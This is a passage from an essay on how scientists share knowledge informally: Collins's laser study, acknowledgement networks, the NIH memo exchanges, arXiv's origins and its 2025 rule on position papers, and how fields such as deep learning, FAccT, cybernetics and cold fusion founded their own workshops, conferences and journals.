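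The electrodes are the best example. For one design, the source laboratory passed on equations for their curved shape and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One laboratory found them impossible to make, but another British laboratory had made them roughly, with templates and a file, and an American laboratory had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked. Collins estimated that the laboratory in difficulty could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to the others. It had complete written information but did not know how little the precision mattered.

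Nobody could pass on the skill second-hand. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and both failed. This is further evidence that the particulars alone were not enough.

The case does not entirely rule out the simpler explanation. By the time Collins wrote, an unusually detailed article had appeared, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, and a group at an American university was trying to build a laser from it. The group began by telephoning the authors to ask whether the tolerances were right, so its attempt was not a fair test of what a full description can do. Even after a visit, attempts to build a laser often failed, and the builders had to visit or telephone again.

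### What a questionnaire can record

Collins generalised from this case to criticise Crane, Crawford and others. He argued that their questionnaires treat knowledge as a set of packages passed between people, so that respondents can say what they received and from whom. Someone can sensibly say that Mr Jones taught them to solve equations in the third week of January, but not that he taught them to use symbols that week. People pick up such abilities gradually and without noticing, so they cannot name the source even when they answer honestly.

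Even when an idea came from a specific person, people often forget who it was. Collins cites a theoretical physicist who told the sociologist Jerry Gaston that six months after hearing an idea, many people no longer remember who suggested it.

The criticism of surveys is fair but limited, because Collins also got his information by asking scientists questions. His advantage was that he could check their answers against the lasers themselves, by seeing which ones worked and using differences in design to work out who had learned from whom. A questionnaire that asked about visits, shared equipment and periods of work elsewhere would have found many of the same twelve links. Collins accepted that his study partly supported the surveys, since it also found that friendship and past acquaintance shape who communicates with whom.

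We can't infer from the shape of a network in these surveys what knowledge flows through it. In the laser case, a survey would count a visit as a tie even if the host answered every question but volunteered nothing.

### Does the argument apply to theory?

In several surveys, theorists did not report learning a great deal through informal channels. This suggested that theorists, who don't have equipment to build, might get everything they know from written work. Collins replied that a source can be important even if people are unaware of it. That is true, but it also means that no survey could count against the claim that informal channels are important to theorists.

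His positive argument is philosophical, that even logic depends on skills nobody can fully write down. Lewis Carroll made the point with a story in which a tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but refuses to draw the conclusion until Achilles writes down the rule that permits it. Achilles adds the rule as another premise, and the tortoise asks for a rule that permits the use of that one. The demands never end unless, at some point, a person knows how to draw a conclusion without being given a rule for it.

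This shows that theoretical work involves tacit knowledge, but not that theorists need to visit one another to get it. Anyone with a mathematics degree already knows how to draw a conclusion and how to use the letter x. Contact matters when some people in a field have a skill that others lack, and Collins gives a reason to expect this mainly in new fields. He chose the TEA laser partly because it was so new that scientists could have learned little of the necessary know-how as students. The same reasoning suggests that a young theoretical specialty depends on contact more than an old one with good textbooks. Researchers in a young specialty may share a sense of which simplifications are safe, or which problems are hopeless, that none of them has yet written down.

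No study in this group tests that prediction. Collins said he did not know how to observe the growth of theoretical concepts directly, and called his laser an "untypically suitable" illustration of the thesis. A test would need some equivalent of the working laser. For example, researchers could give a new theoretical method to two groups of readers, let only one group talk to the method's inventors, and see which group could solve an unfamiliar problem with it.

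Theorists do talk to one another. In *Acknowledgments-based networks for mapping the social structure of research fields*, Petrovich (2022) used the acknowledgments printed in articles to map the social structure of recent analytic philosophy, a subject with no apparatus. The acknowledgments are evidence of informal contact, but comments on a draft are put into words, so they do not show whether any tacit knowledge was also passed on.

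### Counting thanks

Acknowledgements already exist in large numbers, so researchers can study them without asking anyone to fill in a questionnaire. They also record ties that author lists miss. *Kudos to you!*, a study of three German political science journals from 2010 to 2017, found only a sparse network of co-authors, but a good deal of hidden collaboration once it included acknowledgements. *The structure of informal support in the production of scientific knowledge* compared co-author and acknowledgement networks in ten leading sociology journals from 2000 to 2009. The acknowledgement network was more cohesive, and scholars who drew heavily on informal help tended to write in smaller teams.

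The German study also found that scholars from the same institution were more likely to thank each other and to write together. This is a form of homophily, the tendency of people to form ties within their own group. It fits badly with Price's picture of researchers whose real attachments lay outside the universities that paid them.

The largest study of this kind is *Informal connections outweigh coauthorship ties in academic impact*, which Danús, Dinneen and colleagues published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. They used the acknowledgements in political science articles to measure what they called the invisible college. According to Reissman's *Want To Succeed in Academia?*, the data came from 129,750 articles by around 86,000 authors, published between 2003 and 2023. The team built one network from co-authorship and another from acknowledgements, and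 followed both over time.

They measured success by the number of articles a scholar had published, the h-index and a Euclidean score. The h-index is the largest number h such that the scholar has h papers with at least h citations each. The Euclidean score is the square root of the sum of the squared citation counts, which gives more weight to a few very successful papers. A scholar with ten papers cited ten times each has an h-index of 10 and a Euclidean score of about 32. A scholar with a single paper cited 100 times has the same total citations, but an h-index of 1 and a Euclidean score of 100.

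According to Times Higher Education's *Informal research ties 'more important' than co-authorship* (2026), about a quarter of the scholars studied did not appear in anyone's acknowledgements, and these scholars had "significantly lower publication success". The gap remained after the team matched scholars on gender, seniority, research methods, region and institutional prestige. Informal ties also predicted success better than co-authorship did.

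"Significantly" here means statistically significant, which indicates little about the size of the gap. With 86,000 people, a quarter of them in one group, a difference of less than 2 percent of a standard deviation would pass the usual test. Matching discards some people and raises that threshold somewhat. The finding that the gap exists is secure, but the gap's practical importance depends on its size.

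A more serious difficulty is that able researchers may attract more thanks. They write papers that others cite, and they also give comments that others ask for. Matching can't remove this difficulty, because two scholars of the same gender and seniority at equally prestigious universities may still differ greatly in ability. Suppose there are 1,000 scholars, half of them able, and that informal contact does nothing for anyone's work. Able scholars get 20 citations per article and the others get 10. If 90 percent of the able scholars and 60 percent of the others receive thanks, the result is as follows.

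| | Able scholars | Other scholars | Average citations per article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thanked at least once | 450 | 300 | 16 |
| Never thanked | 50 | 200 | 12 |

A quarter of these imaginary scholars go unthanked, as in the real data, and those with informal ties get a third more citations than those without, entirely because of differences in ability. The real gap may have a different cause, but the gap alone doesn't show whether it does.

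The comparison with co-authorship has the same weakness. An article with two authors may thank ten people, so acknowledgements provide many more observations per article. They could predict success better than co-authorship simply because they measure a scholar's reputation more finely.

Acknowledgements do not record help accurately either. Authors decide for themselves whom to thank, and *Attribution of credit in acknowledgements*, a 2026 paper on medical reviews, describes the norms as largely uncodified and implicit. An author may thank a famous professor for one remark at a seminar and forget the student who found the mistake in the proof. Price and Beaver's own paper became a chapter of the later edition of *Little Science, Big Science*, and Garfield (2005), in *Price DJD and Beaver DD. "Collaboration in an Invisible College"*, pointed out that the book's acknowledgements did not mention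 that Beaver co-wrote the paper.

Informal contact could raise a scholar's citations without improving the work, because people who have read a draft are more likely to know about the finished article and cite it. If those citations came at the expense of equally good work by less connected people, the field as a whole would gain nothing. The researchers warn that unequal access to informal ties may reinforce existing inequalities. PDRI-DevLab's *Does the hidden college contribute to a gender gap in academic success?*, a related project at the University of Pennsylvania, is examining whether such ties explain part of the gap between men's and women's publication records.

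Sandra González-Bailón, the study's senior author, told Times Higher Education that scholars should put some of their energy into building structures of support, because "the investment will pay". The study compared scholars who already had more contacts with scholars who had fewer, so it does not show whether making more contacts helps a scholar. The advice may still be good, and Menzel's zoologist would probably have agreed with it.

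## Histories of preprint exchange, from mailed memos to arXiv

Researchers usually send a draft to their friends first. In 1961 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, began an experiment in mailing drafts to everyone active in a specialty at once. The experiment closed six years later, soon after journal editors agreed to refuse papers that had been circulated through it. In 1991 a physicist started arXiv, a preprint server that distributed drafts in much the same way by computer. Journals tolerated arXiv, and it is still running.

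### Memos by mail

Errett Albritton, a seventy-year-old NIH administrator, worked out the scheme for the NIH's Information Exchange Groups (IEGs) in January 1961 with two biochemists, David Green and Philip Handler. According to Heenan and Weeks (1971), in *Informal Communication Among Scientists*, a member mailed a manuscript to the NIH, where staff photographed it, printed copies and sent one to every other member of the group. Nobody reviewed or edited it. The NIH called these items memos, and they could be preprints, comments on other members' memos, requests for information or complaints.

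Each group had a chairman, usually a leading scientist in the area, who picked the first members and had the final say on later applicants. Members had to be actively working on the subject. They promised to send memos as well as receive them, and to credit anything they learned from a memo as a personal communication. A memo could therefore establish who had a result first, although the NIH insisted that it was not a publication.

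Some well-connected scientists saw no need for this. Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, told Albritton that there was already "far too much careless and rapid communication" in his field. Cobb (2017), in *The prehistory of biology preprints*, points out that Crick had spent much of the previous six years circulating his own informal papers through the RNA Tie Club, a private circle of about twenty scientists studying how genes specify proteins. Sydney Brenner, another molecular biologist, declined in 1963 because he considered existing informal contacts sufficient. They probably were for him, but people outside such circles had more to gain. Green thought that the memos kept scientists abroad, including some in communist countries, as well informed as Americans. By 1965 Crick had changed his mind and was proposing members for a new group. One of its most important memos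 was his "wobble hypothesis" about how cells read the genetic code.

The first group, IEG 1, studied how cells make the molecule that carries their energy. It grew from 32 members to 224 in three years and 386 in four. Price and Beaver took their author counts from its memos. Green described the group in *Science* in January 1964, and six more groups followed, on subjects such as blood clotting, muscle contraction and the genetic code. When the programme closed in February 1967, the seven groups had 3,663 members in 46 countries and had circulated 2,561 memos. Cobb dates these totals to the end of 1965, but Heenan and Weeks give a membership of about 1,800 for October 1965.

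An exchange like this gets expensive quickly, because each new member receives all the memos and also writes some. In its first year IEG 1 had 32 members and 14 memos, or about 450 copies. In its third year it had 224 members and 143 memos, or about 32,000 copies. (The copy counts are rough, since people joined throughout the year.) Membership had grown sevenfold and the number of copies about seventyfold. At the end of 1965 Albritton put the cost of the whole programme at $161,000 a year, or about 48 cents a copy and $89 a member. The projection for 1966 was over $400,000. The NIH print shop also fell behind, and some memos took two months to go out, about as long as a paper took to appear in *Science*.

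### What members got from the memos

Near the end of the programme, the NIH asked members whether a memo had ever influenced one of their research decisions and, if so, to give the memo's number. According to Cobb, 94 percent of those who answered this question (456 of 483) reported a good influence. Only 1,077 members returned a usable questionnaire, so the 456 were 42 percent of those who replied and 12 percent of the membership. The 94 percent is surely too high for the membership as a whole, because members whom a memo had helped had more reason to look up its number. But 12 percent is probably too low, because the questionnaire arrived at about the same time as the news that the programme was ending, and many members whom the memos had helped may not have bothered with it.

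The answers give some idea of how the memos helped. Of the 456, 329 said a memo had given them a new lead earlier than they would otherwise have had it, and 235 said one had saved them from repeating someone else's work. Only eight people in the survey reported a bad influence.

Albritton had also hoped for discussion, but the experiment failed to produce it. About 90 percent of the memos in IEG 1 were preprints of papers that later appeared in journals. In a 1965 survey of IEG 6, the group on interferon (a protein that cells make in response to viruses), only 15 of 120 respondents named useful comments on a manuscript as a main benefit. Cobb found no evidence that the groups led to more debate.

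The format may have discouraged criticism, because a member who criticised a paper by memo did so in front of several hundred colleagues, some weeks late. A private letter was faster and less embarrassing for both sides, and the surveys would have missed most of the letters that memos prompted. Members also didn't read very closely. On average, they estimated that they read about 40 percent of memos completely or in large part, and only the titles of another 28 percent.

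### The editors' ban

In January 1966 Albritton asked 39 members who were also journal editors whether the groups threatened their journals. Most said no, including the editor of the *Journal of Biological Chemistry*, who was passing on the view of an international commission of biochemical editors. The commission had changed that view by September.

The immunologists were the first to act. Their group, IEG 5, had gained over 600 members in little more than a year, and the American Association of Immunologists had its own journal to protect. At the association's meeting in April 1966, members voted 56 to 39 for a resolution against the group. They complained that the memos were too public for unrefereed work, because they were complete papers that might supersede the journals, but also too private, because a government agency had no business sending them only to a select list.

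*Nature* then attacked the groups over several issues, sometimes sarcastically, and suggested that the NIH spend the money on making journals more efficient. The editor of *Science* called the memos "government-subsidized shoddy merchandise".

In September 1966 the commission of editors met in Vienna, with 13 journals represented. The editors agreed that their journals should refuse any paper that had circulated as a memo, and that authors should not circulate a paper once a journal had accepted it. Most had not consulted their societies or editorial boards. Nearly all the memos in a group like IEG 1 were papers on their way to a journal, so members would now have to choose between the group and the journal publications their careers depended on.

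The NIH announced in November that it would close the groups. It said that the experiment had shown the idea was workable, and that the groups had grown too large for its facilities. Green, who was hardly neutral, thought that the editors were really afraid their journals would lose "status and prestige" if members got the same papers six months to a year earlier. The survey suggests that the groups posed little threat to the journals. By the NIH's count, 91 percent of those who answered a question about journals still read them as before. Heenan and Weeks excluded people who had also ticked certain other answers and still got 58 percent.

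The ban and the expense both became serious in the same year, so it is hard to tell which did more to end the programme. The interferon group, which had 250 members, kept going after 93 percent of them voted to continue, and it lasted at least into the late 1970s. It found support from the American Institute of Biological Sciences, limited memos to eight pages and printed them at reduced size. A small group could evidently survive both the ban and the loss of NIH money, though editors may have minded an eight-page memo less than a full manuscript. The interferon researchers also had more to lose, because theirs was the only group whose members typically read more than a tenth of their memos completely.

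### A dissenter in the first group's field

The central question in the field IEG 1 covered was how cells use the energy released by oxidising food to make ATP, the molecule in which they store energy. Most biochemists wrongly believed that an unidentified chemical compound carried the energy from oxidation to ATP production, and several laboratories spent years looking for it. In 1961 Peter Mitchell, a biochemist at Edinburgh, proposed that there was no such compound. In his chemiosmotic theory, oxidation drives protons across a membrane inside the cell. The protons then flow back and drive the production of ATP, much as water behind a dam drives a turbine.

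*Nature* published Mitchell's 1961 paper, and *Biological Reviews* ran a long version of the argument in 1966. Mitchell, who had left Edinburgh because of illness, also built his own channel for spreading his ideas. *Catalogue of the papers and correspondence of Peter Dennis Mitchell FRS* (Hayward, Nardone and Powell, 1997) records that he spent £70,000 turning a ruined country house in Cornwall into a private research institute. The institute published two books on the theory, in 1966 and 1968, which biochemists called the "grey books" after their covers. The first was the 192-page *Chemiosmotic coupling in oxidative and photosynthetic phosphorylation*. More than 150 scientists came to stay and talk over twenty years.

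Around 1979 the sociologists Nigel Gilbert and Michael Mulkay interviewed 34 researchers about how the field had received Mitchell's theory. In *A possible history of the field*, one of them recalls that the big laboratories thought the 1961 paper "interesting but eccentric". Another explained that biochemists learn to purify and crystallise things, which can't be done with a gradient. The theory first caught on with a British group that studied a side issue, chemicals that let oxidation continue but stop ATP production. Mitchell's theory easily explained these chemicals, which the older theory had trouble explaining. Young British researchers then took the theory to American laboratories. One of them had to give a seminar at a leading laboratory after only a year of doctoral work, and realised halfway through that the audience was behind on the subject.

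Antony Crofts, who belonged to the British group as a student, wrote in the obituary *Peter Mitchell* (1992) that by 1965 experiments had shown the effects the theory predicted. The leaders of the field took another ten years to accept the theory, grudgingly. Mitchell won the Nobel Prize in 1978.

Neither Cobb nor Heenan and Weeks mention Mitchell, so the group's part in the dispute is unclear. But the field ignored his theory during the years when, according to Green, the exchange kept its members "fully informed in record time of all important developments". Mitchell struggled because few people with the old training wanted to work through an argument full of unfamiliar physics, and faster mail would not have changed that. People who moved between laboratories conveyed some of what the papers could not, as in Collins's study of lasers.

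The field's resistance to Mitchell's theory was more reasonable than it looks now. Crofts admits that the theory rested on very few clues in 1961. When Mitchell visited Cambridge the next year, three laboratories claimed to have disproved it by isolating the missing compound. Mitchell was later wrong about other things, including how the enzyme that makes ATP works and whether another enzyme in the chain pumps protons. Gilbert and Mulkay warn that many of their interviewees told the story as David against Goliath, and that other versions are possible. People also remember this story because Mitchell turned out to be right, and nobody has counted the self-published books by dissenters who were wrong.

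### How physicists came to arXiv

By the mid-1960s, particle physicists had been mailing one another preprints for decades. Some of them then proposed a Physics Information Exchange, modelled loosely on the NIH groups. To save money, it would send one copy of each preprint to each participating library instead of to every physicist. Simon Pasternack, the editor of the *Physical Review*, argued that the exchange would put journals out of business or turn them into depositories. He suggested that journals refuse any paper that had circulated in more than about 75 to 100 preprint copies.

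The exchange ran for a trial year, mainly as a list of new preprints, which was much cheaper than mailing every preprint to everyone. Readers wrote to the authors for copies. In 1969 the library of the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center (SLAC), which was collecting about three thousand preprints a year, helped start a similar list that had some 1,600 subscribers within a year. SLAC had also begun to put its card catalogue of preprints into a database called SPIRES, as *Physicists Thriving with Paperless Publishing* recounts.

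Physicists could learn from the lists which preprints existed, but authors still decided whom to mail copies to. A physicist at a famous university might get a paper weeks before one at a small college. Paul Ginsparg, a theorist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, wanted to reduce this unfairness. He recalls in *Preprint Déjà Vu* (2017) that he spent a couple of afternoons in August 1991 writing a program that received papers by email, stored them and sent them to anyone who asked. He expected about a hundred papers a year from one small community, and thought the program would be needed for only about three months.

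This was the beginning of arXiv, though the name came later. It moved to the web in 1993 and spread to the rest of physics, then to mathematics, computer science and other subjects. By 2014 it held a million papers. Ginsparg suggests in *It was twenty years ago today* (2011) that SPIRES probably helped it catch on early by adopting its numbering of papers. Before that, according to *Automating the Horae* (2016), physicists used preprints all the time but had trouble finding, storing and citing them. So when Ginsparg started, there were already readers who wanted the papers and a library system that catalogued them.

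### Why the journals tolerated it

The NIH groups and arXiv are only two cases, and they differ in many ways. Other cases between and after them help narrow down the explanation.

| Channel | How readers got a paper | Intended users at the start | Response of journals | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH groups, 1961 | The NIH mailed every memo to every member | 32 biochemists | Leading biochemical journals agreed to refuse circulated papers | Closed in 1967, except for one group |
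| Physics Information Exchange, mid-1960s | Mostly by writing to the author | Particle theorists | Editors campaigned against it | A trial year |
| arXiv, 1991 | By email, later from the web | A small group of particle theorists | Tolerated it | Still running |
| e-Biomed, 1999 | From the web | All biomedical researchers | Publishers lobbied against it | Dropped within four months |
| bioRxiv, 2013 | From the web | Biologists | Most came to accept preprinted papers | Still running |

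Cheap copying helped arXiv grow. Ginsparg's program sent papers only to people who wanted them, and an extra reader cost almost nothing, so there was nothing like the NIH's printing bill. But e-Biomed, a proposal for a repository of biomedical papers, had the same advantage and failed. Harold Varmus, then the director of the NIH, and the biochemist Patrick Brown championed it. Brown (2013), *An interview with Patrick O Brown*, says that arXiv "just grew organically" from informal exchange in a small community. Varmus, by contrast, proposed e-Biomed for a whole branch of science at once, on behalf of the agency that funded much of it. According to Cobb, a federation of biological societies threatened to use its influence in Congress against the NIH's budget.

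arXiv started small, which gave publishers time to see its effects. Cobb thinks its gradual growth calmed them, along with evidence that it was not hurting their income or prestige. The biochemical editors did not wait for such evidence. When they met in Vienna, the largest of the NIH groups was only months old and already had over 1,100 members.

Physics journals also had less to lose from a faster way of sending preprints, because by 1991 particle physicists already got their news from preprints. They still needed journals to certify their work for the people who hire and fund physicists, a role that *Innovation in Scholarly Communication* (2008) calls the field's "interface with officialdom". A ban on papers that had circulated as preprints would also have been harder to enforce than in biochemistry, because physics journals would have had to refuse a large part of the field's work.

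Biochemists needed certification just as much. The NIH had always said that its groups would complement the journals, but this evidently did not reassure editors who had never seen such an arrangement work. When biologists started bioRxiv in 2013, they could point to two decades of arXiv. *Preprinting Microbiology* (Schloss, 2017) reports that by 2017 journals broadly agreed that a preprint did not count as prior publication, and that *Nature* and *Science* were among those that accepted preprinted papers.

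There are too few cases to tell how much each of these differences mattered. The safest plan for a new field would be to copy all of them by starting with people who already exchange drafts, keeping costs low and leaving certification to somebody else.

### Moderation and the rule on position papers

arXiv does not peer-review papers, but it doesn't accept everything either. A first-time author generally needs an endorsement from somebody who has already posted papers in the same area. The endorser vouches that the author belongs in the field and does not check the paper for errors. Volunteer moderators, who are experts with other jobs, then look at each paper to see whether it fits the subject and is recognisably research. Both steps make arXiv a gatekeeper, although a much less strict one than a journal.

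On 31 October 2025, arXiv tightened its practice in computer science for review articles (also called surveys), which summarise existing work, and position papers, which argue for a view. Moderators had accepted such papers at their discretion. *Attention Authors* (2025) announced that a journal or conference must now accept the paper after peer review before arXiv will, and that the author must supply proof. Research papers are unaffected. 404 Media, a technology news site, corrected a story that had made the restriction sound much wider.

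arXiv's reason, which the HKUST Library quotes, is that language models have made papers "fast and easy to write", especially papers without new results. It was receiving hundreds of review articles a month. *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* (2025) had compared the flood to an attack that overwhelms a website with traffic, and argued that a bad survey can do more harm than a bad research paper because it misleads more people.

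It is less clear that the rule targets the right papers. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) tested the assumption that reviews are more likely than other papers to be machine-written, using a large set of arXiv papers, and concluded that the results cast doubt on the decision. Even if the assumption is true, the rule may not remove most machine-written papers. Suppose arXiv gets 1,000 reviews and 10,000 research papers, and machines wrote 20 percent of the reviews and 10 percent of the research papers. Excluding all the reviews would remove 200 machine-written papers and leave 1,000, and would also exclude 800 reviews that people wrote. However, moderators are short of time, and they can check a letter of acceptance much faster than a paper.

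arXiv now refuses position papers in computer science until a journal has accepted them. This reverses the usual order, in which a preprint puts an idea on record and lets people criticise it before a journal decides whether it is sound. In 1966 the restriction came from journals, when biochemical editors refused papers because they had already circulated.

Much depends on how moderators classify a paper. Experiments and theorems are plainly research, but a paper that defines a new problem, or argues that a common method will fail in future systems, could count as research or as a position. Mitchell's 1961 paper was mostly an argument, with a list of claims that others could test. A moderator given a similar paper in computer science would have to decide whether a testable proposal counts as a result.

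The rule is hardest on specialties with few journals or conferences of their own. *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community* observes that people post surveys on arXiv partly because few formal venues welcome them, and proposes creating one with strong peer review. A new journal could fill this gap, but not if it requires authors to post a preprint on arXiv first, as the new journal for AI alignment does, because arXiv would not take a position paper until the journal had accepted it.

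The Stanford Digital Repository has invited Stanford authors to deposit the papers that arXiv now turns away, and it gives each one a permanent identifier immediately. Authors without a university can use a public repository. Either way, the paper has a public date and a stable copy, but it does not appear in the listings that computer scientists check for new work, so its author has to send it to readers directly.

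## Histories of fields that founded their own workshops, conferences and journals

Researchers who found a workshop, conference or journal usually want to do more than circulate papers, which a mailing scheme or preprint server can do. They also want to attract recruits and show outsiders that the field is serious. An early conference followed by a journal seems likely to speed up a young field, and four fields with very different outcomes give some idea of whether it does. Deep learning now dominates artificial intelligence, and research on fairness in machine learning has a well-established conference. Cybernetics was famous in the 1950s but did not last as a single discipline. Cold fusion researchers have met regularly since 1990 without persuading most physicists that the effect exists.

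### Deep learning

Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks that have many layers, each working on the previous layer's output. In 2007 most machine-learning researchers thought such networks were too hard to train. Those who disagreed knew one another, partly through a programme run by CIFAR, a Canadian research institute. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the main figures, both taught that August at a five-day summer school in Toronto, alongside specialists in biological vision (CIFAR, *Neural Computation & Adaptive Perception Summer School*, 2007).

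In December the group held its own meeting alongside NIPS, the leading machine-learning conference. It took place on a Thursday afternoon, between the main conference and the official workshops at Whistler, a ski resort. According to NIPS's *Neuro-Thursday*, entry and the bus to Whistler afterwards were both free. The organisers wanted to discuss very basic questions: how to define deep learning formally, what kinds of problem it suited, and how to make progress on the difficult optimisation problem of training the networks.

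Established conferences soon began hosting workshops on deep learning. In 2009, Hinton, Bengio and others ran one on learning "feature hierarchies" at ICML, one of the two large machine-learning conferences. By 2011 the other, NIPS, also had a deep learning workshop. NIPS's *Deep Learning and Unsupervised Feature Learning* lists its topics, which included goals for the next five or ten years and critiques of deep learning.

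Bengio and Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, founded the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2012 and first held it in May 2013, in Scottsdale, Arizona. Bengio and Lecun (2013) explained in *International Conference on Learning Representations 2013* that representation learning mattered to research on vision, speech and language, but the people working on it had "no common venue". The new conference kept ties to existing institutions. It shared a site with AISTATS, an older conference on statistics and artificial intelligence, and presenters of its oral papers could submit longer versions to a special topic of an established journal, the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*.

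ICLR's main novelty was open peer review, with papers and reviews posted online. Deep learning researchers already relied heavily on arXiv for news, and KDnuggets' *The ICLR Experiment* (2016) points out that some preprints had started whole subfields before they were published. ICLR therefore did little to spread news, but it offered certification by reviewers who knew the subject and a place to meet.

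ICLR is now one of the three leading machine-learning conferences, with ICML and NeurIPS (formerly NIPS), but it is hard to say how much it contributed to the field's growth. In the autumn of 2012, a deep network from Hinton's group won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The deadline for the first ICLR came a few months later, on 15 January 2013, according to its call for papers. The contest win is the field's most famous result, and it would have drawn in many students and companies even without a new conference.

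### Fairness in machine learning

Banks, employers and courts increasingly use machine learning to help make decisions about people, and these decisions can treat some groups worse than others. When the data scientist Cathy O'Neil left a job in 2011 to study such problems, she knew of hardly anyone else who was thinking about them. In 2014 she attended a one-day workshop at NIPS in Montreal called Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML). In her report, mathbabe's *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), she is delighted that the workshop happened at all and notes that it was full of computer scientists.

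The organisers were Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist, and Solon Barocas, who studies the ethics of data-driven decisions. President Obama had ordered a 90-day review of big data at the start of 2014. To make the case for the subject, Hardt and Barocas (2014), in *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, cited the review's warning that big data technologies could cause harms beyond the loss of privacy.

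Machine-learning conferences had neglected the subject, but researchers on educational and employment tests had been asking since the 1960s whether a test is fair to different groups. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, published four years after the first workshop, found that much of the mathematics in the two fields was directly comparable. This is because a test question corresponds to an input of a machine-learning model, and the scoring rule is usually a simple model that adds up the answers, perhaps with weights. The workshop made the problem visible to computer scientists, but testing researchers did not attend, though computer scientists could have learned much of the mathematics from them.

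In February 2018 the workshop led to a two-day conference at New York University called FAT*, with over 450 people expected (FAT*, 2018). Benthall explains in *Critical reflections on FAT\* 2018* that the asterisk is a programmer's wildcard, which stands for anything, because the conference also succeeded workshops on subjects such as recommender systems and the ethics of language processing. The conference affiliated with the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists, in 2019 and became ACM FAccT after the 2020 meeting.

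The organisers kept adjusting the conference as it grew. For 2020 they created separate tracks for law and for the social sciences and humanities, and added a session for criticism of the field, including its blind spots. *Critiquing and rethinking at ACM FAT 2020* (2020) traces that session to a similar workshop at NeurIPS two years earlier.

*Four Years of FAccT* (2022) cites several scholars who credit the community with bringing disciplines together and raising awareness of the social and legal effects of technology. Some of these scholars are not neutral. Barocas, for example, co-founded the workshop, and Alexandra Chouldechova was a programme chair of the 2019 conference. The paper also reports warnings from members of the community about troubling trends in its research.

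### Cybernetics

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, animals and societies. Its central idea is feedback, in which a system uses the results of its actions to correct itself, as a thermostat does. Established journals accepted work in the field, and *Philosophy of Science* published its founding paper, by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and the engineer Julian Bigelow, in 1943. But no journal or conference had an audience that included engineers, physiologists and social scientists.

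The Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation sponsored ten conferences between 1946 and 1953, chaired by the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch. Physical scientists and biologists met psychologists, linguists and the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson. The History of Anthropology Review describes the participants' hope that the language of information and feedback would allow scientists to model all organisms, from the cell up to whole societies. The conferences were originally titled "Circular Causal and Feedback Mechanisms in Biological and Social Systems". According to Umpleby's *A Short History of Cybernetics in the United States* (2008), the physicist Heinz von Foerster suggested calling them "Cybernetics" after Wiener published a book of that name in 1948.

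The participants published proceedings only for the last five Macy conferences. The American Society for Cybernetics' *The Macy Conferences* reports that the first five were by all accounts the liveliest, so outsiders missed the best of the discussion. Journals followed, including *Kybernetik* in 1961, now published as *Biological Cybernetics*, and *Kybernetes* in 1972.

By then cybernetics was already dividing. In 1956, three years after the last Macy conference, a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched artificial intelligence as a separate subject. Engineers, biologists and social scientists went on using feedback in their own disciplines without needing to call it cybernetics. The American Society for Cybernetics itself says the field is still difficult to delineate "as a coherent whole".

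Whether this counts as failure is debatable. 4S's *Awakening Cybernetics* contrasts two views from historians and sociologists of science. Andrew Pickering called cybernetics "antidisciplinary" because it ignored the boundaries between disciplines instead of combining their perspectives. Geof Bowker described it as a would-be universal discipline with an "imperialist rhetoric". If Pickering is right, nobody should have expected departments of cybernetics, and the spread of its ideas through other fields was a success.

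The format of the conferences probably also played a part. Participants came as guests from secure posts in other disciplines and returned to them afterwards. They shared a vocabulary but had no common experiment like the phage group's, and no course to train students as cyberneticians.

### Cold fusion

On 23 March 1989 the electrochemists Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann told a press conference at the University of Utah that they had achieved nuclear fusion on a tabletop. They had used a palladium electrode to pass a current through heavy water, which contains the hydrogen isotope deuterium. They said this produced more heat than chemical reactions could explain, and that deuterium nuclei must be fusing inside the metal.

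Physicists had strong reasons to doubt this. At the normal spacing of the nuclei in a deuterium molecule, fusion is too rare by forty or fifty orders of magnitude. On the evening of the announcement, a colleague of the Caltech physicist David Goodstein said that "if it were true, they'd both be dead", because about half of deuterium fusion reactions release a neutron, and enough fusion to produce the claimed heat would have released a deadly number of neutrons.

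Goodstein, in *Whatever Happened to Cold Fusion?*, dates the end of the cold fusion controversy to an American Physical Society session on 1 May 1989, when two of his Caltech colleagues discredited the claim. Messinger, Metzler and Price (2026), in *Gatekeeping*, think this is too early. They point to a workshop that October, which the National Science Foundation helped sponsor and which brought sceptics and supporters together. Messinger and Metzler work on cold fusion themselves, and all three describe their history as "partial", meaning both incomplete and not impartial.

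By then, the established journals were becoming less open to the field. Julian Schwinger, a Nobel laureate in physics, submitted a hypothesis to *Physical Review Letters* in August 1989 and suggested experiments to test it. By Schwinger's account, the reviewers ignored the experiments and complained that he had not proved his assumptions. He resigned from the American Physical Society over the contempt they had shown him.

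Supporters of cold fusion held their own international conference in Salt Lake City in March 1990, which attracted more than 200 researchers and journalists. The third conference, in Japan in 1992, had over 300 people. Goodstein wrote that the fourth, in Hawaii in 1993, had "all the trappings of a normal scientific meeting", with 250 scientists and more than 150 papers. But he thought the trappings were misleading, because the participants felt under siege and tended to accept one another's results at face value for fear of giving outsiders more ammunition.

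Goodstein also wrote that refereed journals almost never published papers on cold fusion, which was an exaggeration. Ackermann (2006), in *Indicators of Failed Information Epidemics in the Scientific Journal Literature*, counted 60 papers in major indexed journals in 1993, and 909 between 1989 and 2001, including papers by critics. But the yearly total for all publications fell steeply, from 320 in 1990 to 20 in 2001.

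Critics and supporters disagree about whether the field also isolated itself. The physicist Bob Park wrote in 2008 that its defenders had retreated to annual conferences "to which skeptics were not welcome" (quoted in New Energy Times' *The Bob Park Cold Fusion Archive*). Messinger and colleagues deny this, noting that John Huizenga, a leading critic, attended the conference in 1990 and for some years afterward. Even if the conferences admitted critics, though, few may have wanted to attend.

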